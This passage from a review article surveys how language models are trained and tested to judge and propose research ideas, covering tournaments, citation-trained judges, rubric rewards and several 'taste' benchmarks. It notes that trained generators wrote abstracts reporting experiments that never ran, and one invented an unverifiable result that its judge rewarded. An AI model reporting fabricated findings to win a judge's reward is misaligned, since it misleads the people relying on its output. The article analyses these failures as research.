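which is the same curve as the preference formula for reward models, on a different scale. After the comparison, $A$'s rating changes by $K(S_A-E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. With $K=32$, a hypothesis rated 1,400 gains about 8 points for beating one rated 1,200, but the weaker one would gain about 24 for an upset. A hypothesis can therefore earn a useful rating without meeting every other one.

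Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which accompanied the paper in *Nature*, describes a system that rates ideas in a tournament and develops the highly rated ones further. The tournament selects for more than interestingness. One component reviews hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty, and most of the computation goes into checking claims against literature and data. Another component groups similar hypotheses so that the search covers a wider range.

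Google DeepMind compares Co-Scientist's tournament to AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. In Go, the rules determine the winner, so a player with a rising rating is getting better, whereas in Co-Scientist a model judges which hypothesis wins the debate. If its verdicts tend to favor detailed mechanisms over simple ones, detailed mechanisms will rise through the ratings whether or not they are true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, says that when a model's review or a debate provides the feedback, somebody still has to check whether the verdict is valid.

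The laboratory tests independently check some of the hypotheses, but they are only a limited check on the ranking. Experts chose which leukaemia drugs to test, so both the system and people had selected the successful one. Nature Asia notes that the developers intend a scientist always to be involved. That is sensible for medicine, but it makes the tournament's own contribution hard to isolate. To measure it, researchers would have to test some low-ranked hypotheses as well, or compare the full system with one that picks hypotheses at random for further development.

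### From games to research

Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their game experiments by removing the model of interestingness, leaving the rest of the system unchanged and counting how many skills the agent learned. They could do this because practice required few resources and a program could check each success. There is no similar way to count worthwhile research questions, and a choice that looks poor after a month may look excellent after ten years.

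Early tests can still show whether an agent's choices are informative. In *rTaste* (2026), a team of agents reads a paper and designs five small experiments to find out whether a research direction deserves more investment. Under the instructions, an experiment is useful only if its outcome isn't obvious in advance. All five then run with the same limits, before any ranking can remove the ones that look unpromising. This avoids the selection problem in Co-Scientist's laboratory tests, although a short experiment can't measure a direction's long-term importance.

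*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) comes closer to removing the judge from a research loop. It compares two arms of a project on navigation for four-legged robots, one with an oracle called kkanbu and one without. An earlier version of the loop had collapsed into chasing leaderboard scores, but neither arm did. The arm with the oracle falsified 20 of the 27 hypotheses it finished testing, and the other falsified 19 of 27. The loop's structure, including its fixed rules for fair comparison, was enough to prevent the collapse. However, different researchers ran the two arms, and the number of falsified hypotheses doesn't measure how good each arm's questions were.

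## How are models trained to propose ideas that people or communities value?

Co-Scientist and The AI Scientist use judgments of ideas to decide what to pursue next. Such judgments can also be used to train the model that writes the ideas. Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker this way, using citation forecasts from Scientific Judge, and call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

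### Learning which paper gets cited

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv. They matched papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. For example, papers with 20 and 12 citations can form a pair, but papers with 100 and 80 can't, because the lead is only 20%. This left 720,341 pairs, of which 598,426 (83%) came from physics, so the community in question is mostly physicists.

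Scientific Judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is trained with GRPO, which compares eight attempts at the same pair, so the model learns from a pair only when some attempts are correct and others are wrong.

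The main test used 1,000 other pairs of papers with wider citation gaps, each at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. The judge had to choose correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25% and always choosing the first paper would score zero. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's score from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6%. A 4-billion-parameter judge rose from 58.1% to 77.3%.

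The judges also generalized to papers and measures outside the training data. The larger judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in its training pairs. It also picked the ICLR submission with the better review scores 88.5% of the time, but this test was easy because the pairs came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions. On biology preprints, the smaller judge reached only 56.3%, about three points better than before training. The low score matters because Tong and colleagues used the smaller judge to train the generator.

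### The tournament

For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025, Scientific Thinker wrote titles and abstracts for eight follow-up ideas at a time. The judge compared every pair, which takes 28 comparisons, and answered the question it had learned to answer: which would have more citations if both came out at the same time? An idea's reward is its win rate,

$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

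where $G$ is the number of ideas and $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise.

As in the earlier example with four ideas, the mean reward is always 0.5, because each of the $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons produces exactly one win.

Suppose one group consists of four excellent ideas and another of four rewordings of the original abstract. If the judge can rank both groups, each gets the rewards 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO reinforces the best rewording exactly as strongly as the best excellent idea. The tournament also can't correct a fault that every idea shares. If all eight abstracts exaggerate equally, none loses reward for it.

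### Did the ideas get better?

Tong and colleagues gave the trained and untrained versions of a 30-billion-parameter model the same 200 papers and asked each version for one idea per paper. The trained version won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% when the papers were published later in the year than its training papers. It also won 61.0% of comparisons against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

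Most of this improvement didn't depend on citation data. The researchers repeated the training with the 4-billion-parameter judge before it was trained on any citation pairs, relying on an ordinary small model's judgments of what gets cited. The resulting generator still won 73.0% of comparisons with its starting point. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 on the later papers.

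Language models also decided the winner of each pair. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted, using the same prompt about citation counts that the judge used in training. Tong and colleagues defend this by showing that the panel's majority vote was right for 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But those papers described finished work, so this accuracy doesn't show that the panel can rank proposals. If the panel and the judge both favor a certain style regardless of quality, training on the judge will earn more of the panel's votes without improving the research. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

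One of their published examples illustrates this worry. The original paper argued that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly strengthens what a model can already do. The untrained generator proposed making the model's answers more varied before reinforcement learning starts. The trained generator proposed a bonus during reinforcement learning for unlikely but promising solutions. All three evaluators preferred the second idea, mostly because other researchers could adopt it more easily, which is a reasonable guide to citations. Gemini 3 Pro also called it "more elegant, better-branded, and arguably more fundamental", and although branding may well attract citations too, it isn't what most people mean by scientific taste.

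Both abstracts also describe successful experiments that never took place. The prompt calls for an abstract like a typical paper's, which would report results. A judge that reads only the abstract cannot check whether the experiments happened. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) identifies a related weakness in judges that see only the final text. Such judges can reward an idea for hiding earlier work and penalize one for citing it.

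### Scoring an idea against a goal

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that Tong and colleagues' pairs share a field but not a research goal, so a judge can do well by noticing fashionable topics or how an abstract phrases its results. They instead use a language model to extract the goal and central idea, but not the findings, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. The reward model uses these to predict which of five levels the paper's citations per year fall into, from almost none to 40 or more.

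The five levels become rewards of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5. Unlike a win rate, the average reward can rise as the ideas improve, as judged by the reward model. However, ideas at the same level tie. The generator writes four ideas for each goal, and if all four receive the same level, they provide no training signal for GRPO. Because the four ideas share a goal, a popular topic raises all their scores and gives none an advantage, but a popular method can still help one idea score above the others.

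The reward model predicted the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one level 90.6% of the time. The evaluators, again language models, compared each of the generator's ideas with a published one for the same goal. They rated 51.66% of its ideas as impactful after training, up from 30.66% before. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses experimental results instead of citations, and trains its judge on which of two ideas performed better.

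### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations average over thousands of people, whereas *TIGER* trains a separate generator for each researcher. It collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models write 2,000 candidates, five per request. Two PhD researchers rated every candidate from −2 to 2. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also scored the candidates and served as additional "researchers".

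A separate reward model was trained on each set of ratings, then kept fixed while it was used to train a generator based on Qwen3-8B. When the first PhD researcher had rated two ideas differently, the reward model trained on that researcher's ratings ordered them correctly 76.6% of the time, and the model trained on the second PhD researcher's ratings did so 74.7% of the time. When the second researcher had rated two ideas differently, that researcher's own model was correct 80.0% of the time and the first researcher's model 74.6%. Most of what the models learned about one researcher's taste therefore also applied to the other's.

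The reward for an idea is

$$R=T-\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-s_d}{4}-p_{\text{format}}-p_{\text{length}}$$

The taste score $T$ is the reward model's predicted rating of the idea after a neutral rewrite, which is meant to remove promotional words and unsupported certainty without changing the scientific content.

The sum contains five penalties, one for each score $s_d$ from the quality judge. The judge reads the original wording and scores the idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. An idea loses faithfulness points if it presents hoped-for results as established, the fault that went unpunished in Scientific Thinker's abstracts. The last two terms subtract 2 for a wrong format and up to 2 for length. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and reaches its maximum at 4,000.

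If the reward model predicts a rating of 1.2 for an idea, penalties for quality and length can still make its reward negative. For example, the quality judge might give it 4 for faithfulness and coherence, 3 for feasibility and significance, and 2 for novelty, which lowers its reward by 1.0. It loses another 0.5 for being 2,500 characters long, so its reward is −0.3. A shorter idea with a predicted rating of 0.5 and quality penalties of 0.5 gets 0, so GRPO favours it. The five quality penalties can subtract up to 5 points, while a PhD researcher's rating scale spans 4 points, so general standards of quality can easily outweigh personal taste.

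In the final test, each PhD researcher chose between ideas from their own generator and ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. The first chose TIGER's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17 of 30. Both results favour TIGER, but random choices would produce 19 or more about 10% of the time, and 17 or more about 29% of the time. The researchers also didn't compare their generators with the untrained Qwen3-8B or with each other's. We therefore don't know whether they would judge the ideas to be better after training, or whether either would notice that their generator was personalised.

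The language models did make such comparisons, and each chose the generator trained for it over those trained for the other two. Terra chose its generator over the untrained model in 60 of 76 pairs. Only Terra judged the ablations, which remove one part of the reward at a time.

| Part removed | Pairs the full system won |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| Taste reward | 51 of 76 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |

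Removing the quality judge hurt performance by far the most. Without it, the generator still learned from a reward model trained on Terra's scores, but Terra preferred the full system's ideas nine times out of ten. Evidently, a model of someone's taste can predict that person's ratings fairly well and still be a poor training target on its own. The effect of rewriting is less certain, since 45 of 76 is close to an even split. All three results come from a language model whose scores range from 0 to 7, so taste can count for more relative to the penalties than it does for the PhD researchers.

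In another of TIGER's comparisons, Terra preferred the trained generator to the best of eight untrained ideas, also in 60 of 76 pairs. But Terra's reward model picked the best of the eight on taste alone, while training used the quality penalties too. Given the quality judge's importance, this difference may explain some of the preference, so the comparison doesn't show that training works better than selection.

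### Rubrics taken from published papers

People can also choose the research question themselves and train a model only to plan the work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a plan for a goal it is given, so a human still decides whether the goal is new or valuable.

The goals came from 6,872 accepted machine-learning papers. One language model read each paper and wrote up to three goals, each with 15 requirements for a good plan. Another selected the best goal and cut its requirements to ten. One example goal is to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Some of its requirements, such as full automation, repeat the goal. Others come from the paper's own solution, including a trial-and-error method and a rule for when to stop editing, so a plan that solves the problem another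 way would lose points on them.

The grader is a frozen copy of the model in training, Qwen3-30B. It can grade usefully because it is given the list of requirements, which the planner lacks, and checking a plan against a list is easier than writing the plan. A requirement counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfies seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward is the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or has the wrong format. Without the word limit, plans grew longer, since a longer plan has more chances to satisfy a requirement.

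This design has the strongest human evidence of the methods here. In a study by Goel and colleagues, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's in 70.0% of comparisons, and the trained model's plans averaged 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds a comparison with Grok-4-Thinking, in which experts preferred the trained model's plans for 59.6% of goals.

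The experts found the trained model's plans sounder, but preferred them only 36.4% of the time for feasibility and 43.7% for clarity. The grader was poor at detecting unnecessary cost and effort, so training didn't discourage complicated plans. Goel and colleagues stopped early, at step 100, because after about step 120 the grader's scores kept rising while scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rose less.

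Training models to imitate published work worked less well than training them with the reward. In a smaller model, training on summaries of the papers' solutions cut the share of requirements that Claude judged to be met from 12.0% to 3.4%. The summaries were vague, and the model copied their style while ignoring explicit instructions. Kale and colleagues saw a smaller drop, with their impact rate falling from 30.66% to 26.61% after imitation and rising only with reinforcement learning.

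### Rewarding the parts of a proposal

A research proposal can combine a bold idea with an impossible experiment, and a single overall score doesn't show which part led to it. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) scores the parts separately. "Night science" is the loosely structured, intuitive side of research, as opposed to orderly hypothesis testing.

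The agent receives only the title of a research award from the US National Science Foundation. The training set has 4,414 of these titles. The agent takes up to five steps before it submits a proposal, and at each step it can search the literature, stage a debate between imagined experts, invert a common assumption or write. For every action except writing, it chooses a creativity level from 1 to 5, so a search can stay close to the topic or reach into a distant field.

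GPT-4.1 provides the reward. It splits the proposal into separate ideas and scores each from 1 to 5 for distance from earlier work and for relevance to the title. It also scores the feasibility of each experimental plan. The reward is

$$R=\tfrac13\left(\overline{P}+\min F+\overline{V}\right)$$

where $\overline{P}$ is the average score for distance from earlier work, $\overline{V}$ is the average relevance and $\min F$ is the feasibility of the weakest plan.

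Suppose a proposal has three phases that score 4, 3 and 5 for distance from earlier work, 4 each for relevance, and 4, 4 and 1 for the feasibility of their plans. The reward is the average of the mean distance, the lowest feasibility and the mean relevance, or (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3. Using the lowest feasibility score prevents two sound plans from offsetting an impossible one. But the agent could raise its reward to 3.83 by deleting the third phase, which contains the most original idea.

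Training nevertheless made the proposals look more original. Kargupta and colleagues compared them with reconstructions of the funded projects, which GPT-5.1 wrote from the award records and the papers that probably resulted. GPT-5.1 then judged the 8-billion-parameter agent's proposal more original than the reconstruction in 56.3% of cases, compared with 2.5% for the untrained model and 68.7% for a 14-billion-parameter agent. There were 491 test cases, but the percentages may exclude a few in which the comparison gave no verdict.

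The agents still usually lost to the reconstructions on expected citations. Tong and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter Scientific Judge, used here as the evaluator, favoured the smaller agent in 29.9% of cases and the larger in 33.2%, up from about 1% for the untrained models. The reconstructions are hard to beat because GPT-5.1 had information about how the projects turned out.

Much of the improvement came from the reward rather than the creativity levels. An agent with the same actions and reward but no levels reached 46.6% for originality and 24.9% for citations. Kargupta and colleagues also tried rewarding the intermediate steps for exploring new directions. Originality rose to 61.6% and the citation figure fell to 26.2%. One proposal from this version, about online lectures, reported a retention improvement of 3.5 standard deviations that nobody could verify. The feasibility prompt instructs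 GPT-4.1 to favour specific technical details, a criterion that an invented figure can meet.

In a small human check, two experienced researchers judged 33 comparisons, with some overlap, and agreed with the language-model evaluators 76.7% of the time on impact and 72.4% on originality.

### Whose judgement does the model learn?

In all five methods, the generator's reward comes through a language model rather than directly from the people the reward is meant to represent. TIGER uses the model to imitate a known person's ratings, while Night Science uses the model's own opinion.

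| Method | Whose judgement | Form of the reward | Who assessed the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Thinker (Tong and colleagues) | Researchers who cite papers, mostly in physics | Win rate against other ideas for the same paper | Three language models |
| Citation levels (Kale and colleagues) | Researchers who cite computer science papers | Predicted citation level | Language models |
| *TIGER* | One researcher or language model, plus a general quality judge | Predicted rating minus penalties | Two PhD researchers, 30 pairs each, and three language models |
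| Rubric rewards (Goel and colleagues) | Authors of accepted papers, as language models interpret them | Share of ten requirements met | 25 experts on 100 goals |
| Night Science (Kargupta and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Average of three scores, with feasibility set by the weakest plan | Two language models, with two researchers checking 33 comparisons |

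## Do researchers agree on what is interesting, and do models agree with them?

A reward model can learn people's judgments of research only to the extent that people agree. Agarwal and colleagues built AutoDiscovery around surprise because they considered interestingness too subjective to automate. But in a study of mathematical theorems published in November 2026, Gangloff found that judgments of interestingness were largely shared. Much of the dispute can be explained by a difference in what each needed to measure. To use interestingness, AutoDiscovery would have needed a judgment of each new hypothesis, whereas Gangloff looked at what communities of mathematicians had already picked out.

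### Which theorems do mathematicians single out?

Gangloff's main data come from Mathlib, a large library of theorems whose proofs the program Lean has checked. The library contains three kinds of evidence that somebody thought a theorem stood out. Each file's documentation lists its main results, 3,205 theorems in total. Four curated lists, such as Wiedijk's "100 theorems", link to particular theorems. Comments in the code refer to 1,684 theorems by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

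Gangloff then measured features of every theorem that are available once it is proved. These include the lengths of the statement and proof, the length of the chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, the mix of subfields the proof draws on, and how predictable the statement is to a language model. A theorem's score is a weighted sum of these features, with weights fitted to each group's selections.

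The test measures how often the score ranks a theorem the group singled out above a theorem from the same subfield that the group didn't single out. Random ranking would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

| What ranks the theorems | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of proof length to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
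| A language model that reads the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features plus the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Adding information about how often later proofs used a theorem made no difference. This is encouraging for an agent that must choose before anyone has used its results.

To find out how much the groups share, Gangloff fitted one common set of weights $w_0$ and compared it with each group's own weights $w_c$:

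$$s_c=\frac{\text{AUROC}_c(w_0)-0.5}{\text{AUROC}_c(w_c)-0.5}$$

The table gives ranking accuracy as AUROC, where chance is 0.5. For main results, the common weights reach 0.758 and the group's own weights reach 0.783, so the common weights achieve 91% of the group's above-chance accuracy (0.258/0.283). The share is 99% for the curated lists and 98% for the named theorems.

These percentages are shares of the signal that the features capture, and an accuracy of 0.783 still puts about 22% of pairs in the wrong order. When two groups are compared, only 3–10% of the theorems that either singled out were singled out by both. But the groups share a preference for theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and that rest on many earlier results from several subfields.

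Subfields such as algebra and probability don't seem to have their own tastes, at least none that these features can express. Individual authors do, but their weights differ only slightly from the common ones. Similarly, in *TIGER*, a reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings also predicted most of the other's preferences.

The common weights partly carry over to other libraries. In Metamath, a separate collection of formal proofs, they predicted which theorems are on the "100 theorems" list almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). But they ranked theorems with names that don't refer to a person, such as the commutative law, below ordinary theorems (0.416). The common weights evidently miss some results that mathematicians value for being basic.

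When the language model was given the proof as well as the statement, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach, survey and treat as landmarks. A new theorem isn't in the canon yet, so this knowledge is of limited use to an agent looking for one. But the model's performance doesn't depend only on the canon. In papers posted after its release, it was still better than the features at identifying the results that authors chose to state in their introductions, though the features are weaker on such papers because informal proofs leave most of their dependencies unstated.

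Neither method is good at choosing between close variants. Gangloff had a language model write dull versions of 1,467 singled-out theorems, such as special cases and weakened forms. Without features that gave away the answer through the surrounding text, the weighted score picked the real theorem from among its variants 33% of the time, compared with 21% for random choice. That advantage mostly disappeared on types of variant the weights hadn't been fitted to. This matters for a research agent because it can easily generate fifty versions of one idea.

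### Why individuals can disagree when communities agree

Individual researchers agree much less than Gangloff's groups do. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals to sort research ideas into four tiers. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.047, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on the rough order of the ideas than on the exact tiers, scoring 0.307 on a measure that counts near misses as partial agreement. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of peer review that found a kappa of 0.17.

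Researchers can agree only weakly with each other and still have a strong collective preference. Suppose one idea in each pair is better and every researcher independently picks it 60% of the time. Two researchers will then agree in only 52% of cases ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a majority of 101 such researchers will pick the better idea about 98% of the time. So Agarwal and colleagues and Gangloff can both be right, since the former describe a single person's verdict and the latter a community's.

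The calculation assumes that people make independent mistakes, which is often false. Gong and colleagues also recruited 174 junior researchers, with about 21 rating each idea. Individually, they correctly identified the tier of the journal that had published the idea 31.7% of the time on average, and majority voting raised this only to 40.8%. Either they shared many misconceptions or they were judging something other than what gets a paper into a leading journal.

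### Choosing between safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for research choices on which people agree more often, so they could test models on them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Each set of three proposals had four scorers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

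Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and these accounted for 65 of the 353 comparisons.

The benchmark therefore keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. These scores favoured the same proposal as the first researcher's 77% of the time. Using only researchers who had scored both proposals raises this to 83%, but covers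 only 50 pairs.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, which implies it did worse than chance on the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though the instructions discouraged this. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

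Filtering for clear preferences makes the benchmark more reliable but limits what it can show. For ordinary choices between proposals, the original 53% is a better guide than the 77%. Fable 5's 60% shows that the model misses preferences that are fairly clear to people, but not how it would handle close calls, which have no dependable label to compare it with. Those contested proposals could include the most original ones. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a confident researcher's preference counts as correct even if the project would have failed.

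A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed researchers about six minutes alone with each proposal and four to discuss it, and the models couldn't search the web.

The discussion transcripts suggest that disagreements about interestingness are only partly subjective. A language model sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, researchers had different expectations about facts that an experiment could help settle, such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 32% came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work. Only 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is what people usually mean by a difference in taste.

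### Do models recognize novelty?

Novelty seems easier to judge because it depends on what already exists. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) used reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions as its standard. It selected accepted papers with top ratings whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, along with poorly rated papers that were rejected and had the opposite reviews on originality. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, this gave 154 high-novelty ideas and 145 low-novelty ones.

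They also had an older model write 154 ideas without access to the literature, and assumed that each was less novel than the accepted human idea paired with it. A professor checked 30 of these pairs, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

The six models tested as judges were unstable. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a leading conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel. Switching to the simpler question lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points on pairs with a generated idea and changed its verdict on 55.8% of them. Some of these changes may have been to a tie, which counted as a failure. But the instability doesn't depend on the assumption about generated ideas, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

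No prompt works best for every model, either. When judges rated human ideas one at a time, removing a warning against trivial novelty raised GPT-5.4's score by 10.0 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Searching the literature helped some judges and misled others. One judge agreed with the reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel, but dismissed it after reading separate papers about each concept. The AI Scientist's dedicated novelty checker did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

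Developers often use such judges to decide which of two idea generators is better. When Sternlicht and colleagues did this, changing only the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and shifted the stronger generator's win rate by up to 29 percentage points. A small lead for one generator may therefore be due to the wording of the prompt.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions instead of whole ideas. Their standard was 1,434 questions that authors had pursued in 746 computer science papers. Language models reconstructed these questions from the text. Other models read the background papers and wrote five new questions for each of these. The model judges tended to rate the generated questions as more novel than the authors' questions, and more strongly so when they saw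 the questions side by side. Human experts preferred the authors' questions.

The automatic comparison gave the models an advantage because it set the best of five generated questions against a single question from the authors. If all six were equally good and no scores tied, a generated question would score highest five times out of six. This may explain some of the judges' preference, but not why the experts disagreed. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that many generated questions were narrow or stayed too close to one source. The judges often missed this unless they were explicitly prompted to check for it.

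Other judges rarely use the ends of the scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six leading models on 1,381 research ideas that people had scored from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models put most ideas in classes 3 and 4. They were off by only about one point on average, but their macro-F1 was between 15.1 and 17.1 out of 100. Macro-F1 weights all five classes equally, so a model that almost never uses 1 or 5 scores badly. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that models look for some novelty even when there is none.

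The models' written reasons resembled the human reasons much more than their scores did. Schopf and colleagues therefore tried to extract a better score from the reasoning itself:

1. The model reasons about the idea's novelty without giving a number.
2. A simple classifier, trained on human scores, reads the model's internal activations at the end of this reasoning and predicts the novelty class.
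3. The model receives that class and writes its final justification.

The classifier improved on the best alternative by an average of 22.3% in relative terms, but its highest macro-F1 was only 25.2. Schopf and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that models encode more information about novelty than their outputs show. Some of the gain may also come from the classifier learning how people use the five-point scale. Access to the human scores can't explain all of it, though, because ordinary fine-tuning on those scores did worse.

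### Learning a field's standards from its journals

Gong and colleagues trained models to predict journal decisions in eight social sciences. They reduced each published article to a short pitch with its research question and theory, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts had grouped the journals into four tiers. They trained the management models on 4,479 pitches and tested whether they could predict the tiers of 120 newer ones.

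The best model, a fine-tuned version of the small Qwen3-4B, was right 59.2% of the time. The majority vote of the 48 editors and board members, excluding ties, was right 41.6% of the time, and 11 leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. Random guessing would score 25%. In psychology, the best trained model reached 85.5%.

Much of this advantage came from learning where the boundaries between tiers lie. Six of the 11 general-purpose models never used the lowest tier. But when choosing the better of two management pitches, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time, not far behind a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 at 84.3%. The editors also agreed more about the order of ideas than about their tiers. The trained models had seen thousands of examples of ideas matched to tiers, while the editors relied on a written description and their own experience.

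A paper's journal tier is also an imperfect measure of how good its idea was. Journal decisions drew on methods and results that the pitches left out, so an editor could judge an idea well from the pitch alone and still get its tier wrong. Gong and colleagues nonetheless prefer journal decisions to citations, which Scientific Judge was trained to predict, because citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige. They warn that models trained on journal decisions may inherit a bias towards incremental work.

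The standards also change over time. A model trained on papers from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on the newer pitches, while the same model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. A reward model built this way would need regular retraining.

### Can models propose what researchers go on to study?

In the tests so far, models mostly judge ideas that others supplied. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents propose their own. The agents could search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published in those areas in 2026.

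Human papers overlap little on this test. When Zhong and colleagues compared each 2026 paper with the others, the weighted share of matching parts was between 10.5% and 13.9%, depending on the area. The agents' share was roughly 2%, about 18% of the human level. They did somewhat better at citing the same literature, reaching 26% of the human level. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not bring the agents up to the human level.

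The agents' proposals matched human papers on the problem more often than on the solution. Both kinds of match were still rare for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in machine-learning systems, where none of its sets of proposals shared a problem with more than 1.8% of the human papers or an approach with more than 0.2%. Among the human papers, the corresponding figures were 28.3% and 4.0%.

A proposal with no human counterpart could still be a good idea that people overlooked. To check, 11 reviewers assessed 192 documents without being told which were human papers and which were AI proposals. On a 100-point scale, proposals scored 20 points lower than human papers for expected success but only 4 points lower for presentation. The gap in expected success was 26 points for unmatched proposals and 15 for matched ones, which suggests that the unmatched ideas were mostly weaker. However, reviewers labelled 86%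 of the proposals as AI-generated, so their suspicions may have affected their scores.

A model can match human work without having good ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few, but reviewers scored its proposals slightly above the human papers for soundness and clearly above them for contribution. They still thought its ideas were less likely to succeed than those in the human papers.

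### Designing experiments for a problem somebody else chose

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the most impressive result for models. It defines research taste as choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but measures only the last two. The benchmark has eight machine-learning problems, each with a score to improve. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip.

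The researchers recruited 24 human experts. At least two attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt was used as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its runs cost an average of $282, and the experts' cost $9,123.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. They found none in the human submissions either, so this isn't evidence that people were more inventive on these problems. The best human experts did handle uncertainty better. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

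### Why these results don't conflict

The studies use the word "taste" for different abilities and compare models with different standards.

| Study | What the model does | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Chooses between two safety proposals | Agreeing with one confident researcher | 60% for Fable 5, 77% for researchers |
| Gong and colleagues | Sorts management ideas into four tiers | Naming the tier of the journal that published the idea | 59.2% for the best trained model, 41.6% for the expert majority |
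| Zhong and colleagues | Proposes research | Resembling papers that people published later | 18% of the human level for ideas |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designs experiments for a set problem | Improving a measured score | 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempt for Opus 5.5 |

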